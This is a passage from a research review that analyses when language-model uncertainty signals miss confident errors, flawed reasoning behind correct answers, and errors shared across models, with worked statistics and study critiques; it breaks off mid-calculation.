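The figures from Bentegeac and colleagues allow an estimate of how much work a signal would save. Suppose a doctor reviews every answer below the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The published accuracies and error rates imply approximately these results:

| Model and signal | Answers reviewed | Share of all errors reviewed | Error rate among the rest |
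|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, token probability | 28% | 87% | 2% |
| GPT-4o, stated confidence | 38% | 74% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, token probability | 46% | 90% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, stated confidence | 14% | 28% | 18% |
| Phi-3-Mini, token probability | 70% | 88% | 18% |
| Phi-3-Mini, stated confidence | 46% | 48% | 42% |

GPT-4o's token probability is good enough for deciding which examination answers a doctor should check first. Reviewing just over a quarter of them would cover most of the errors. With Phi-3-Mini's token probability, a doctor would have to review 70% of the answers to cover a similar share of the errors, and nearly a fifth of the unreviewed answers would still be wrong. Stated confidence from these older models is a poor basis for deciding which answers to check or leave unchecked.

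Leaving the remaining answers unchecked requires stronger evidence. Even for GPT-4o, about 36 of the roughly 1,800 unreviewed answers would be wrong, which might be acceptable in a study tool but not in a system that recommends treatment. The estimates are also somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same questions they used to measure its performance. A hospital would have to set its own cut-off using graded cases from its own patients.

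No comparable result supports leaving diagnoses from consultations unchecked. A model could reasonably ask the patient another question or refer the case to a doctor when its stated confidence is low. But high confidence is not enough reason to skip the review, particularly when the patient's symptoms point to different diseases or an unusual detail rules out the obvious diagnosis.

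## When is a model confident and wrong?

A confident error is a wrong answer that scores low on whichever uncertainty measure is being used. A better measure would catch some of these errors, but others can't be detected from the model's answers alone.

### Two questions with the same distribution of answers

Suppose a model gives the right target for one drug in 90% of samples and a wrong one in 10%. For a second drug, it gives a wrong target in 90% of samples and the right one in 10%. A signal that depends only on these shares has the form

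$$s(x) = f\bigl(p_1(x),\, p_2(x),\, \dots\bigr)$$

where $p_1$ is the probability of the most common answer to question $x$, $p_2$ is that of the next, and so on. The probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 for both drugs, so the signal is the same for both, whatever function $f$ is. Drawing more samples only estimates the same two numbers more precisely. A function that also used the names of the targets could give different values, but it would need knowledge of the drugs to give the right ones.

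This argument applies to answer frequency, semantic entropy, and the probability or entropy of the answer letters in a multiple-choice test. It doesn't apply to verbalised confidence or P(True), which come from further output that can differ between the two drugs. It also doesn't apply to hidden states, since different hidden states can lead to the same answer probabilities, or to evidence from outside the model, such as a database or a second model. These signals can potentially detect confident errors, but they aren't guaranteed to. Yax and colleagues found that even a confidence measure trained on graded answers mostly followed consistency on unfamiliar topics.

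The argument puts a ceiling on how well a signal can do. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and its samples all agree on 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. If answer frequency ranked every other pair of answers as well as it could, its AUROC would still be only

$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.76$$

The samples would be unanimous on 68 questions, and 12 of those answers would be wrong.

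### Mistakes that every sample repeats

A model can learn a false statement from its training text just as it learns a true one. If most documents about a drug give the wrong target, a model that reproduces them well will give that target too, and will repeat the mistake when sampled again.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that a model repeats each time it is sampled. They generated one answer by always taking the top-scoring token and 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. On science and general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Samples agree more at a temperature of 0.5 than at the usual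 1, so the count of self-consistent errors would probably be lower at 1.

They then tested how well several signals separated each type of error from right answers. The AUROCs below are ranges over four models and two sets of questions:

| Signal | Errors that never varied | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
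| Probe on hidden states | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| The same probe plus a probe on a second model | 0.79–0.88 | 0.89–0.95 |

Semantic entropy scores low largely because of the selection, since the first column contains only errors whose samples agreed. The probe scores are more informative because they show that hidden states contained some information about these errors that carried over to new questions. Each probe was trained on one set of questions and tested on the other. Adding a probe on the hidden states of the second model, which read the first model's answer, improved detection further. When Qwen2.5-72B read the answers of Qwen2.5-7B, the best mixture gave no weight to the smaller model's hidden states. The improvement in that case came from the larger model's hidden states, probably because the larger model knew more of the answers.

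Tan and colleagues did not trace the errors to particular training text. They suggest common misconceptions in the data as one possible cause and later stages of training as another.

Confident errors can be common on harder science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed results from 53 participants in a graduate course, who drew 50 samples per question from GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the results. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement results, compared with about 65% (calculated) of the rest. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave consistent answers less often but was slightly more accurate.

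On 28% of the GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every participant's run, even though the participants had written their own prompts. The model may have learned these mistakes in training, but the result doesn't establish that. Ding notes that some questions seem to be ambiguous or to have the wrong reference answer. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority choice was the same answer in every order only 56% of the time. Some of the agreement between runs therefore came from a tendency to pick a particular letter, which shuffling the options would have exposed.

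### Errors set off by wording

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it answers correctly when asked another way. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors using two sets of general-knowledge questions.

They started with questions that the model knew, meaning that it gave the right answer both when it always took the top-scoring token and in five further samples. They then put a harmless introduction before each question. In one version, a child asks for help with a big school project. In the other, two students named Alice and Bob prepare for a hard test, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes. Finally, they kept the cases in which the model now gave a wrong answer and measured its certainty in three ways:

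- the probability of the first token of the answer
- the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens
- semantic entropy

The threshold for certainty was the value that made the fewest mistakes in separating equal numbers of right and wrong answers. For Mistral 7B with the child's introduction, the threshold on token probability was 0.5, and about 20% of the errors were above it. Across the models, introductions and measures plotted, between 10% and 40% of errors counted as certain. Instruction tuning made the problem worse. About 20% of the errors from Mistral's instruction-tuned version had a probability of at least 0.9. The certainty of Gemma-2-27B's errors was the same as that of the 9-billion-parameter version's, or slightly higher.

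These percentages are shares of the errors on known questions, not of all known questions. Most models made more than 1,000 such errors on up to 20,000 questions. If a model made 1,000 errors on 20,000 questions and was confident in 20% of those errors, it would be confidently wrong on 1% of the questions.

A model that answers one prompt correctly six times may still not "know" the answer, because the prompt may just have been a good one. In a follow-up, *HACK* (2025), Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues tested this by adjusting the models' hidden states in a direction associated with right answers. The adjustment removed up to 22% of errors on questions the models had seemed to know, but less than 8% of errors on the others. This supports distinguishing the two kinds of error, although most errors of both kinds remained.

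Errors of this type are easier to expose than learned mistakes, because rewording the prompt changes the distribution of answers. The model had answered the plain question correctly every time, so a user who sampled both versions would have seen a disagreement. Comparing two altered versions can also expose these errors. On one set of questions, Mistral 7B made confident errors under both introductions for only 28% of the questions where it made one under either. That is still well above the 5% expected for random sets of errors of the same size, so some questions are prone to confident errors in more than one wording. Most studies of answer frequency repeat a single prompt, which can't show which errors depend on its wording.

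### Errors that build on an earlier one

One false statement can lead to further errors, as in the earlier sotorasib example. In a 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues used the term "snowballing" for cases where a model makes a false claim and then generates support for it, although it could identify the claim as false when presented separately.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, measured the effect in long factual answers from Qwen, OLMo and Llama models. An automated checker searched the web for evidence and marked each claim as supported or unsupported. The main measure is the relative risk that the next claim is unsupported:

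$$\text{RR} = \frac{P(\text{next claim unsupported} \mid \text{this claim unsupported})}{P(\text{next claim unsupported} \mid \text{this claim supported})}$$

A claim was more likely to be unsupported when the previous claim was also unsupported. The relative risk, compared with claims that followed a supported one, rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter model. After a supported claim, the next one was unsupported 74% of the time in the smallest model and 29% of the time in the larger one. Multiplying these rates by the relative risks gives about 80% and 50% after an unsupported claim. The larger model was therefore more reliable in both situations, although the paper's title suggests that larger models are less reliable. An error raised the larger model's rate of further errors by about 21 percentage points, compared with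 6 for the smaller model.

An answer can also contain a run of false claims because part of it covers an obscure subject. Chakrabarti tried to establish a cause by comparing each model's token probabilities with those of a stronger model from the same family. Where the two disagreed strongly, a program reduced the spread of their disagreement over possible next tokens but kept its average the same. This removed 35–74% of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. However, the stronger model guided the weaker one throughout, so its knowledge may explain part of the improvement. Replacing the first false claim with a true one and letting the model continue alone would test snowballing more directly.

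Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that followed another false claim than on the first in a run. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it fell from 0.255 to 0.167 nats. These follow-on errors were also almost four times as numerous as first errors. Chakrabarti concludes that semantic entropy cannot detect them, but the comparison includes only false claims. If entropy falls just as much on true claims later in an answer, it could still rank true and false claims correctly. The result does show that a fixed threshold would catch a smaller share of follow-on errors than of first errors.

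The study did not include reasoning traces, so its figures can't be applied directly to a chemistry or biology problem solved in steps. In such a problem, the measured uncertainty should depend on where sampling begins. Continuations that start after a false step will tend to share its consequences, whereas new traces sampled from the beginning may avoid the step and so disagree with the first trace. If most of the new traces make the same false step, the model will again appear certain of a wrong answer.

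### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A second model may not catch the first one's errors, because models often make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from over 350 models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% expected by chance. On the other, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Pairs of more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after adjusting for company and size.

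Random choice sets a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two good models can also appear to share an error when both give the true answer but the answer key is wrong. This might partly explain why more accurate models appear to share more of their errors, since they have fewer real errors left.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, found that 38 models shared more errors on average than expected by chance, even after a correction for tempting options based on other models' choices on the same question. The correction did not account for some questions being harder for every model. They also measured how much structure pairs of models shared in their writing, by testing how well a file-compression program could compress the two models' text together. Pairs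 with the least shared structure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as pairs with the most (0.086 against 0.167), and the relationship was strongest on Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a panel more reliable.

By contrast, Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. The 9.6% includes questions that Llama answered correctly, while the 60% counts only those that both models got wrong. The study's questions also had no fixed answer options, so wrong answers were less likely to match.

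Correlation sharply limits the value of extra opinions. When the errors of $N$ numerical estimates all have the same variance and a pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as precise as that of

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of some quantity. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from one model and 0.59 between answers from different models. Thirty answers from different models were therefore worth about 1.65 independent ones, and thirty from one model about 1.1.

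Larger models' errors may not be much more independent. In a test where models judged other models' responses, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, almost the same as between Google's own models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a smaller open one was only 0.07. But the smaller models were also less accurate, and the most independent panel's majority vote was not always the most accurate.

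Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the same problems once. Error correlation averaged 0.47 between these models and 0.68 between repeated samples from one model. Liu's statistical model shows how much even the lower figure matters. If $a$ is the models' average accuracy, the chance that all $M$ of them are wrong is

$$P(\text{all wrong}) = \prod_{j=0}^{M-1}\frac{(1-a)k+j}{k+j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

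Four models that are each wrong 30% of the time would all be wrong on 0.8% of questions if their errors were independent. If their errors had a correlation of 0.47, this would rise to about 11%. The four may agree on a wrong answer less often than that, because they can all be wrong but give different answers.

All four models agreed on 85% of the MATH-500 problems, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, only 76.9% of unanimous answers were marked right, but the real gap between mathematics and science may be smaller. Six unanimous GPQA answers were marked wrong, which implies that there were only about 26 in total. Liu found that two of the six were right but in a different format. Correcting those raises the figure to about 85%, with a standard error of about 7 points. The marking may have rejected other right answers too. The panel's majority scored only 37% on GPQA, while Claude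 Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 63% on the 48 questions in Ding's test.

The other four cases were in chemistry and physics. In one, every model calculated that a particle in an accelerator would make 2,500 revolutions, but the reference answer was 3,536. The two numbers differ by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the models probably shared an assumption rather than making separate arithmetic errors. In another, all four models gave an energy as 1,900 kJ per mole, whereas the reference answer was the same quantity per gram. It is hard to call this difference in units a shared scientific mistake.

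### Does retrieved evidence help?

A model that reads a reliable source before answering does not depend only on what it learned in training. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues tested this with 34 models and 169 radiology questions in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026). For each question, a separate system searched a curated radiology reference and wrote a report on the answer options, and every model received that report.

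The average share of models that answered correctly rose from 0.74 to 0.81. Agreement also increased, around the right answer on 56% of the questions and around a wrong one on 7%. The share of questions that few models answered correctly rose from 9% to 11%. The experiment does not show whether the reports caused those failures, but a misleading report would push all 34 models in the same direction. Agreement between models that have read the same report is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between models that searched separately. Checking the source directly avoids this problem for a single claim, such as a drug's target.

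### Why might specialised fields have more confident errors?

Some evidence suggests that models often make the same errors in specialised subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The GPQA results suggest the same for science, with the reservations above. None of these studies compared specialised and general questions of equal difficulty, so they do not show that specialisation itself causes confident errors.

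The explanations are conjecture. One is that the literature on a specialised topic is small. If only a few papers discuss a gene, a mistake in one of them has more influence, and different companies will probably train their models on the same papers. But a small literature could also make confident errors less likely, because a model that has seen little about a gene may spread its probability over several answers, and sampling detects errors of that kind. Confident errors should be more likely when the few available papers agree on something false.

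Outdated literature could make a model confident and wrong. If seven of ten papers on a protein describe a function that later experiments disproved, a base model that reflects those papers would give the old answer about 70% of the time. Further training with an equally outdated answer key could push this towards 100%.

Similar names are a third possible cause of confident errors. KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D differ by one letter, and many genes and compounds have names that are nearly as close. A model might apply a well-known fact about one to a less-studied one with a similar name, and make the same mistake in every sample.

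Researchers could test each explanation on its own by asking the same type of question about genes with many or few papers, with or without similarly named neighbours, and before or after a published correction. They would need to count confident errors separately from errors that vary between samples, because a higher error rate alone would not distinguish a false belief from a lack of knowledge.

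## Can a confident, correct answer rest on unsound reasoning?

If ten sampled traces all end in the right answer, the model reliably reaches that answer, but the steps in some or all of the traces may still be wrong. The probability that answer frequency estimates has two parts:

$$p(a \mid x) = p(a, \text{sound trace} \mid x) + p(a, \text{unsound trace} \mid x)$$

Comparing final answers measures only the total. A frequency of 1 is therefore compatible with ten sound traces, ten unsound ones or any mixture.

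An unsound trace can end in the right answer for several reasons. The model may recall the answer. For example, if KRAS G12C often appears in its training text as the target of sotorasib, the model can give that target whatever steps it writes. It may also guess correctly, and a habit such as preferring one answer letter can lead it to repeat the guess in every sample. Two errors may cancel, as when a calculation omits the same factor from the numerator and denominator of a ratio. Or the model may settle on an answer first and then write steps that appear to justify it. Recalled answers and answers chosen in advance should show especially little uncertainty, because they hardly depend on the content of the trace.

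### When does a model settle on its answer?

In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) looked for answers that a model had chosen before it reasoned. They had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answer questions with a full reasoning trace. They cut each trace at eleven evenly spaced points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and made the model answer immediately at each one. They defined confidence at each point as the share of these answers that matched the answer from the full trace, whether or not that answer was right.

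For each trace, the study calculated the rank correlation between confidence and position, which is 1 if confidence rises at every point. It classed a trace as prematurely confident if the correlation was below 0.4. Another model, o3-mini, then split the traces into single statements and checked for flaws, such as a misreading of the question, an unsupported conclusion or a final answer that conflicts with earlier steps.

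| Questions | Flaws per trace, early commitment | Flaws per trace, gradual commitment |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| MuSR (puzzles told as stories) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

Early commitment was associated with nearly three times as many reasoning flaws on everyday questions, but only 11% more on graduate science questions. On MuSR, the group with more flaws changed at some other cut-offs.

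Wrong answers usually have flawed traces, so Gai and colleagues repeated the comparison with correct answers only. On CSQA, o3-mini found a flaw in 10.0% of the traces with early commitment and 4.8% of the others. On GPQA's science questions, the figures were 71.4% and 56.8%, but the gap shrank with a cut-off of 0.5, to 64.5% against 61.0%. Early commitment is therefore a weak sign of flawed reasoning in science.

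On MuSR, 67.2% of the correct answers had at least one flaw in their traces, while 18.7% of the wrong answers had none. These percentages can't describe the same traces as the comparison of early and gradual commitment, because they imply that at least 67.2% of all MuSR traces were flawed. The published flaw rates in that comparison were 66.1% for early commitment and 63.3% for gradual commitment.

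No expert checked the flaws, and o3-mini's judgements vary in quality. One GPQA question asks which of four processes cannot happen at a single point of interaction in the Standard Model of particle physics. In its trace, the answering model acknowledges that four Higgs bosons can interact, then contradicts itself by rejecting that process on the grounds that the necessary coupling doesn't exist. Another published example concerns ideas that a man called James might dislike. The answering model reasons that James would probably favour one option, then chooses a different one. Gai and colleagues count this as a contradiction, although the question requires rejecting an option that James would favour.

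DeepSeek-R1, used as a second judge, agreed with o3-mini on whether a trace had a flaw for 83.8% of CSQA traces. Each judge flagged about a fifth of the traces, so they would agree on about two-thirds by chance. DeepSeek-R1 also flagged about 90% of the traces on GPQA and LSAT and all of them on MuSR. The difference between early and gradual commitment is more credible than the absolute number of flaws.

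The correlation can also miss early commitment. If confidence climbs steadily from 0.90 to 1, the correlation is 1 and the trace counts as gradual, even though confidence was high from the start. Gai and colleagues tried a second measure that compares early and late confidence. On CSQA, the cut-off that best reproduced their original groups appears to correspond to a steady rise of only about one percentage point over the whole trace.

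### Why can low uncertainty be a bad sign?

Suppose two reasoning traces about sotorasib both end with the same near-certainty in G12C. Without any reasoning, the model would have answered G12C 95% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. The first trace hardly changed the model's answer, so its steps are probably not the reason for it. The second trace did change the answer, but may have done so through a false step.

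Low uncertainty at the end of a trace suggests that the answer is correct. Low uncertainty at the start can suggest this too, because models can often answer easy questions correctly straight away, but it is also a reason to doubt that the trace explains the answer. A chemist who needs only the drug's target could take early certainty as a good sign, but one who wants to learn from the explanation should read the steps more carefully. Neither the average uncertainty over the whole trace nor Zhao's test for falling entropy can distinguish early certainty from late certainty.

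Early commitment does not prove that a trace is unsound, since someone who already knows a result can still write a valid derivation of it. Training experiments give somewhat better evidence of a link between the two. Gai and colleagues trained versions of a small Qwen model on Countdown, a task in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Some versions stopped writing steps during ordinary reinforcement learning. When the researchers told one of these to write out its thinking on 100 problems, the judge found 169 flaws, compared with 2 for a version that had kept writing steps. Asked to make 4 from four ones, the version that had stopped wrote the correct sum in its explanation but gave a sum equal to 3 as its answer.

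They then changed the reward to penalise high confidence early in a trace. On hard Countdown problems, accuracy rose from 19.1% to 61.1%, and the share of correct answers with a flawed trace fell from 23.5% to 9.2%. On multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 68.5% to 72.6%, and the share of correct answers with a flawed trace fell from 58.3% to 43.4%.

These results do not isolate the effect of early commitment. The new reward compared the model's answer at each cut with the reference answer, so it also credited failed attempts that had reached the right answer along the way. Without that credit, the accuracy gain on hard Countdown problems was 24 percentage points instead of 42. The correct answers also came from different sets of problems before and after the change.

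Larger Qwen3 base models committed to an answer earlier than smaller ones on chemistry questions. Gai and colleagues see this as a growing tendency to skip real reasoning, but larger models may know more of the answers without working them out.

### How often do correct physics solutions contain an error?

Expert labels give a less pessimistic picture of stronger models. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam in numbered steps. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two language models annotated all of them in a separate debate, and the lead author combined the results into final labels.

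The models reached the right answer in 154 traces, and 24 of these (15.6%) contained an error. Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 by the part that the error played:

| Role of the error | Traces |
|---|---|
| In a line of reasoning that the model abandoned or corrected | 8 |
| In a side claim that the answer did not need | 7 |
| In a calculation, but without changing the answer | 7 |
| In the argument that supported the answer | 2 |

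In one repaired error, the model gave the value of a quantity called the Choi rank as one, but calculated the correct value several steps later. In one side claim, it described the phase of a wave incorrectly, but the question asked only for the amplitude. In one of the calculations, the errors cancelled because the same false factor appeared in both halves of the derivation and its square was one.

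The two failed arguments reached the right answers by luck. One question asked which properties of a violin change when a player puts a mute on the bridge, and whether the last of them goes up or down. That property was a resonance frequency, which falls because the mute adds mass. The model answered "down" because it argued that an amplitude would fall. The other question asked how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that all the nonzero values come in identical pairs. The two values it took to be identical are actually about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

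Two failures among 154 correct answers is a rate of 1.3%, though two cases are too few for a precise estimate. The choice of questions also made such failures less likely, because Yeadon and colleagues removed questions that required only factual recall, and they excluded multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Each model answered each question only once, so the results do not show whether repeated samples would have agreed less where the reasoning was flawed.

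### How does the definition of a flaw change the rate?

The same 154 physics traces have an error rate of 15.6% or 1.3%, depending on whether any false statement counts or only a failure in the argument for the answer. Other definitions give much higher rates:

| Standard | Questions | Share of correct answers with a flawed trace |
|---|---|---|
| Any flaw that o3-mini found | MuSR | 67.2% |
| Any flaw that o3-mini found | GPQA | 57–71%, depending on commitment |
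| Any false statement | Physics, Humanity's Last Exam | 15.6% |
| Failure of the supporting argument | Same physics traces | 1.3% |

Yeadon and colleagues looked for the earliest false statement, even if the model later corrected it or never used it. Testing an approach and abandoning it was not an error unless the model said something false while doing so. They also did not count a missing derivation or a plausible but unjustified claim as an error. A model could therefore state several true facts, skip the argument and give a recalled answer, and its trace would count as free of errors. Those facts would not establish the answer, just as living in the sea and eating krill does not make blue whales mammals. The 1.3% rate could be too low as an estimate of all unsound reasoning, which includes unsupported conclusions as well as false statements.

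By contrast, o3-mini was instructed to count ignored evidence and unsupported conclusions as flaws, which helps explain the higher rates. Gai and colleagues also tested older, smaller models on other questions, so the definition is not the only difference. Measuring its effect alone would require applying both sets of rules to the same traces. The physics results allow this kind of comparison for the two narrower standards.

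*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines flawed reasoning more broadly still. It distinguishes errors within a step from errors in how the steps fit together, and it counts redundant steps as the second kind, so even a valid proof is flawed if it repeats a calculation.

Ling and colleagues also tested whether knowing the right answer helps a model find flawed steps. They gave four models 200 items for each of three types of flaw, with and without the correct answer. Providing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and type of flaw. These results suggest that a model can have the right answer and still be no better at recognising a bad argument for it. Ling and colleagues go too far in concluding that uncertainty about the answer does not cause flawed reasoning, because most of this evidence concerns checking steps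 rather than producing them, and a lack of significance does not rule out a small effect.

### Can entropy locate a bad step?

A signal that identified the false step would be more useful to an expert than one number for the whole trace. Ma and colleagues tested whether token entropy can do this in mathematics. A process reward model, which is a model trained to score individual steps, labelled each step as right or wrong. The AUROCs for entropy were:

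| Model | GSM8K (school) | MATH500 (competition) | MinervaMATH (university or olympiad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

Entropy became less informative as the problems got harder. For Qwen2.5-7B on MinervaMATH, a threshold that accepted 95% of the correct steps also accepted 98.8% of the wrong ones, slightly worse than accepting steps at random. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, and errors by the reward model would affect the scores.

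Ma and colleagues improved most of the results for Qwen2.5-7B by combining each step's score with the scores of later steps. Entropy's AUROC on MinervaMATH, for example, rose from 0.53 to 0.65. The adjustment lowered the AUROC for Llama and Mistral on GSM8K. It also makes a step's score depend on its position in the trace, so some of the improvement may come from wrong steps being more common in some positions.

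Entropy seems to be more useful for a whole response. In *REWIND* (2026), the average token entropy of a response to a MATH500 problem predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.677 for the response's highest token entropy. If wrong answers usually came from one very uncertain token, the highest value should have been the better predictor.

One reason is that much of the entropy in a trace comes from wording. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total, while the highest-entropy tokens were mainly transition words. *ARES* (2025) found that single-token entropy often reflects punctuation and minor words, and that averaging entropy over a short run of tokens was better at finding the important points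 in the reasoning. But an important point isn't necessarily a mistake. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that steps with unusually high entropy did not reliably distinguish right solutions from wrong ones in competition problems. Words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" were sometimes more common in the right solutions.

There is some evidence that entropy tracks errors. *FoE* (2026) reports that root errors, those that no earlier error caused, are most likely where entropy is both high and variable. This is compatible with the low AUROCs. For example, if 5% of steps are wrong, and 40% of wrong steps and 20% of right steps have high entropy, then a high-entropy step is wrong $0.02/(0.02+0.19)$, or about 9.5%, of the time. That is nearly twice the average rate, but more than 90% of high-entropy steps are still right.

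*MedEvo* (2026), which trains models to reason about medical questions, uses entropy as a guide to where to look first for errors. When a trace ends in a wrong answer, the program finds the step where entropy rises most above that of the preceding steps. A separate auditor then reads that step and its neighbours and decides what is wrong.

### Do AI scientists reason scientifically?

In laboratory work, a trace can also be unsound because the model ignores an experiment's result. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, programs that let a language model use tools and read the results before it continues. The study ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight fields, including molecular simulation and identifying unknown compounds.

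Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the hypotheses, tests and evidence in a sample of traces, and the links between them. In 68% of traces, the agents ignored evidence they had collected, and in 53% they made claims they never tested. They revised a belief after contrary evidence in only 26%. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the labels, although approving an existing label is easier than producing the same one independently.

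In one run, an agent retrieved a list of 20 possible structures for an unknown compound. The list included the right one, but the agent never used the list and instead guessed structures one at a time. In another, the agent noticed that its proposed structure would give a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum showed three, but submitted the structure anyway.

Token probabilities were available only for GPT-OSS-120B. Ríos-García and colleagues averaged their logarithms over all the runs on each task:

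| Type of task | Mean log-probability per token | Equivalent perplexity | Traces with ignored evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a set procedure | −0.20 | 1.22 | 82% |
| Planning the synthesis of a molecule | −0.27 | 1.31 | 66% |
| Forming and testing hypotheses | −0.27 | 1.31 | 60% |

Token confidence was highest in the tasks where the agents did best, and some agents came close to a perfect score on the versions with the most guidance. But the agents also ignored evidence most often in these tasks.

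The comparison has several limits. The probabilities come from one model, while the rates of ignored evidence cover all three. Ignoring evidence also matters less in a set procedure, where a tool may return information that the next step doesn't need, than when an agent has to identify an unknown compound. And the averages can't show whether confidence was higher in the runs that ignored evidence, or how often those runs still reached the right result.

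The researchers also gave agents part of an earlier run and let them continue. When the task was to build a machine-learning model, one or two steps from a successful run improved the results. When the task was to identify a compound or plan a synthesis, agents improved only after receiving nearly all of a successful run. In the identification tasks, the last steps of a failed run reduced the success rate to 12% or less. The earlier steps therefore affected the outcome, unlike in a trace that only justifies an answer the model has already chosen. Comparing individual runs of the same identification task would show whether token probabilities are lower when an agent ignores a result that contradicts its hypothesis.

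## How can expert review test an uncertainty signal?

Judging whether reasoning is sound requires readers who know the subject. Stoisser and colleagues ran a small test of this kind on their predictions about genes. They asked a PhD-trained biologist to annotate reasoning traces and published selected comments on two, one with a low CoCoA score and one with a high one.

In the low-uncertainty trace, the model predicts what happens to the gene PDIA6 when researchers reduce the activity of another gene, ALG2, in a line of human leukaemia cells. ALG2 helps attach sugars to proteins. Its reasoning is that reducing ALG2's activity stresses the cell's protein-folding compartment, and that the cell responds by making more PDIA6, which helps proteins fold. The biologist marked each of these steps as true and accepted the conclusion.

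The high-uncertainty trace identifies the gene CD3EAP as calpastatin, a protein that restrains enzymes called calpains. It then reasons that losing CD3EAP would make the calpains overactive, which would suppress a growth-control system and lower the activity of the gene RPTOR. The biologist found the later steps partly plausible, but CD3EAP is not calpastatin, so the conclusion has no support. (CAST, the symbol for the calpastatin gene, is also an old alias of CD3EAP, which may explain the mix-up.)

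The examples illustrate what a useful signal would do. They also show why reviewers need specialised knowledge, since the calpain argument could convince someone who did not check the gene's identity. But two traces can't establish the general pattern that Stoisser and colleagues say expert annotation "confirmed": sound reasoning at low uncertainty and damaging errors at high uncertainty. If half the traces in each group were flawed, a random pair with one trace from each group would still fit this pattern 25% of the time. Stoisser and colleagues do not report how many traces the biologist read, how they chose these two, or whether the biologist knew the scores.

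They also don't report what the experiment showed for PDIA6. Most "up" predictions were wrong even among their least uncertain traces, so a biologist can accept every step of a trace that still predicts the wrong result.

### How many traces does a review need?

Suppose reviewers read $n$ traces, drawn at random from a group, and find no errors. The highest error rate $p$ that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

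$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

If reviewers check one trace and find it sound, the upper limit $p$ on the error rate is 95%. If they check 60 and find no errors, $p$ is 4.9%, so the error rate could still be about one in 20. They would need about 300 traces without an error to bring $p$ down to 1%.

A comparison between two groups needs a different calculation. If the true error rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of traces needed in each group is approximately

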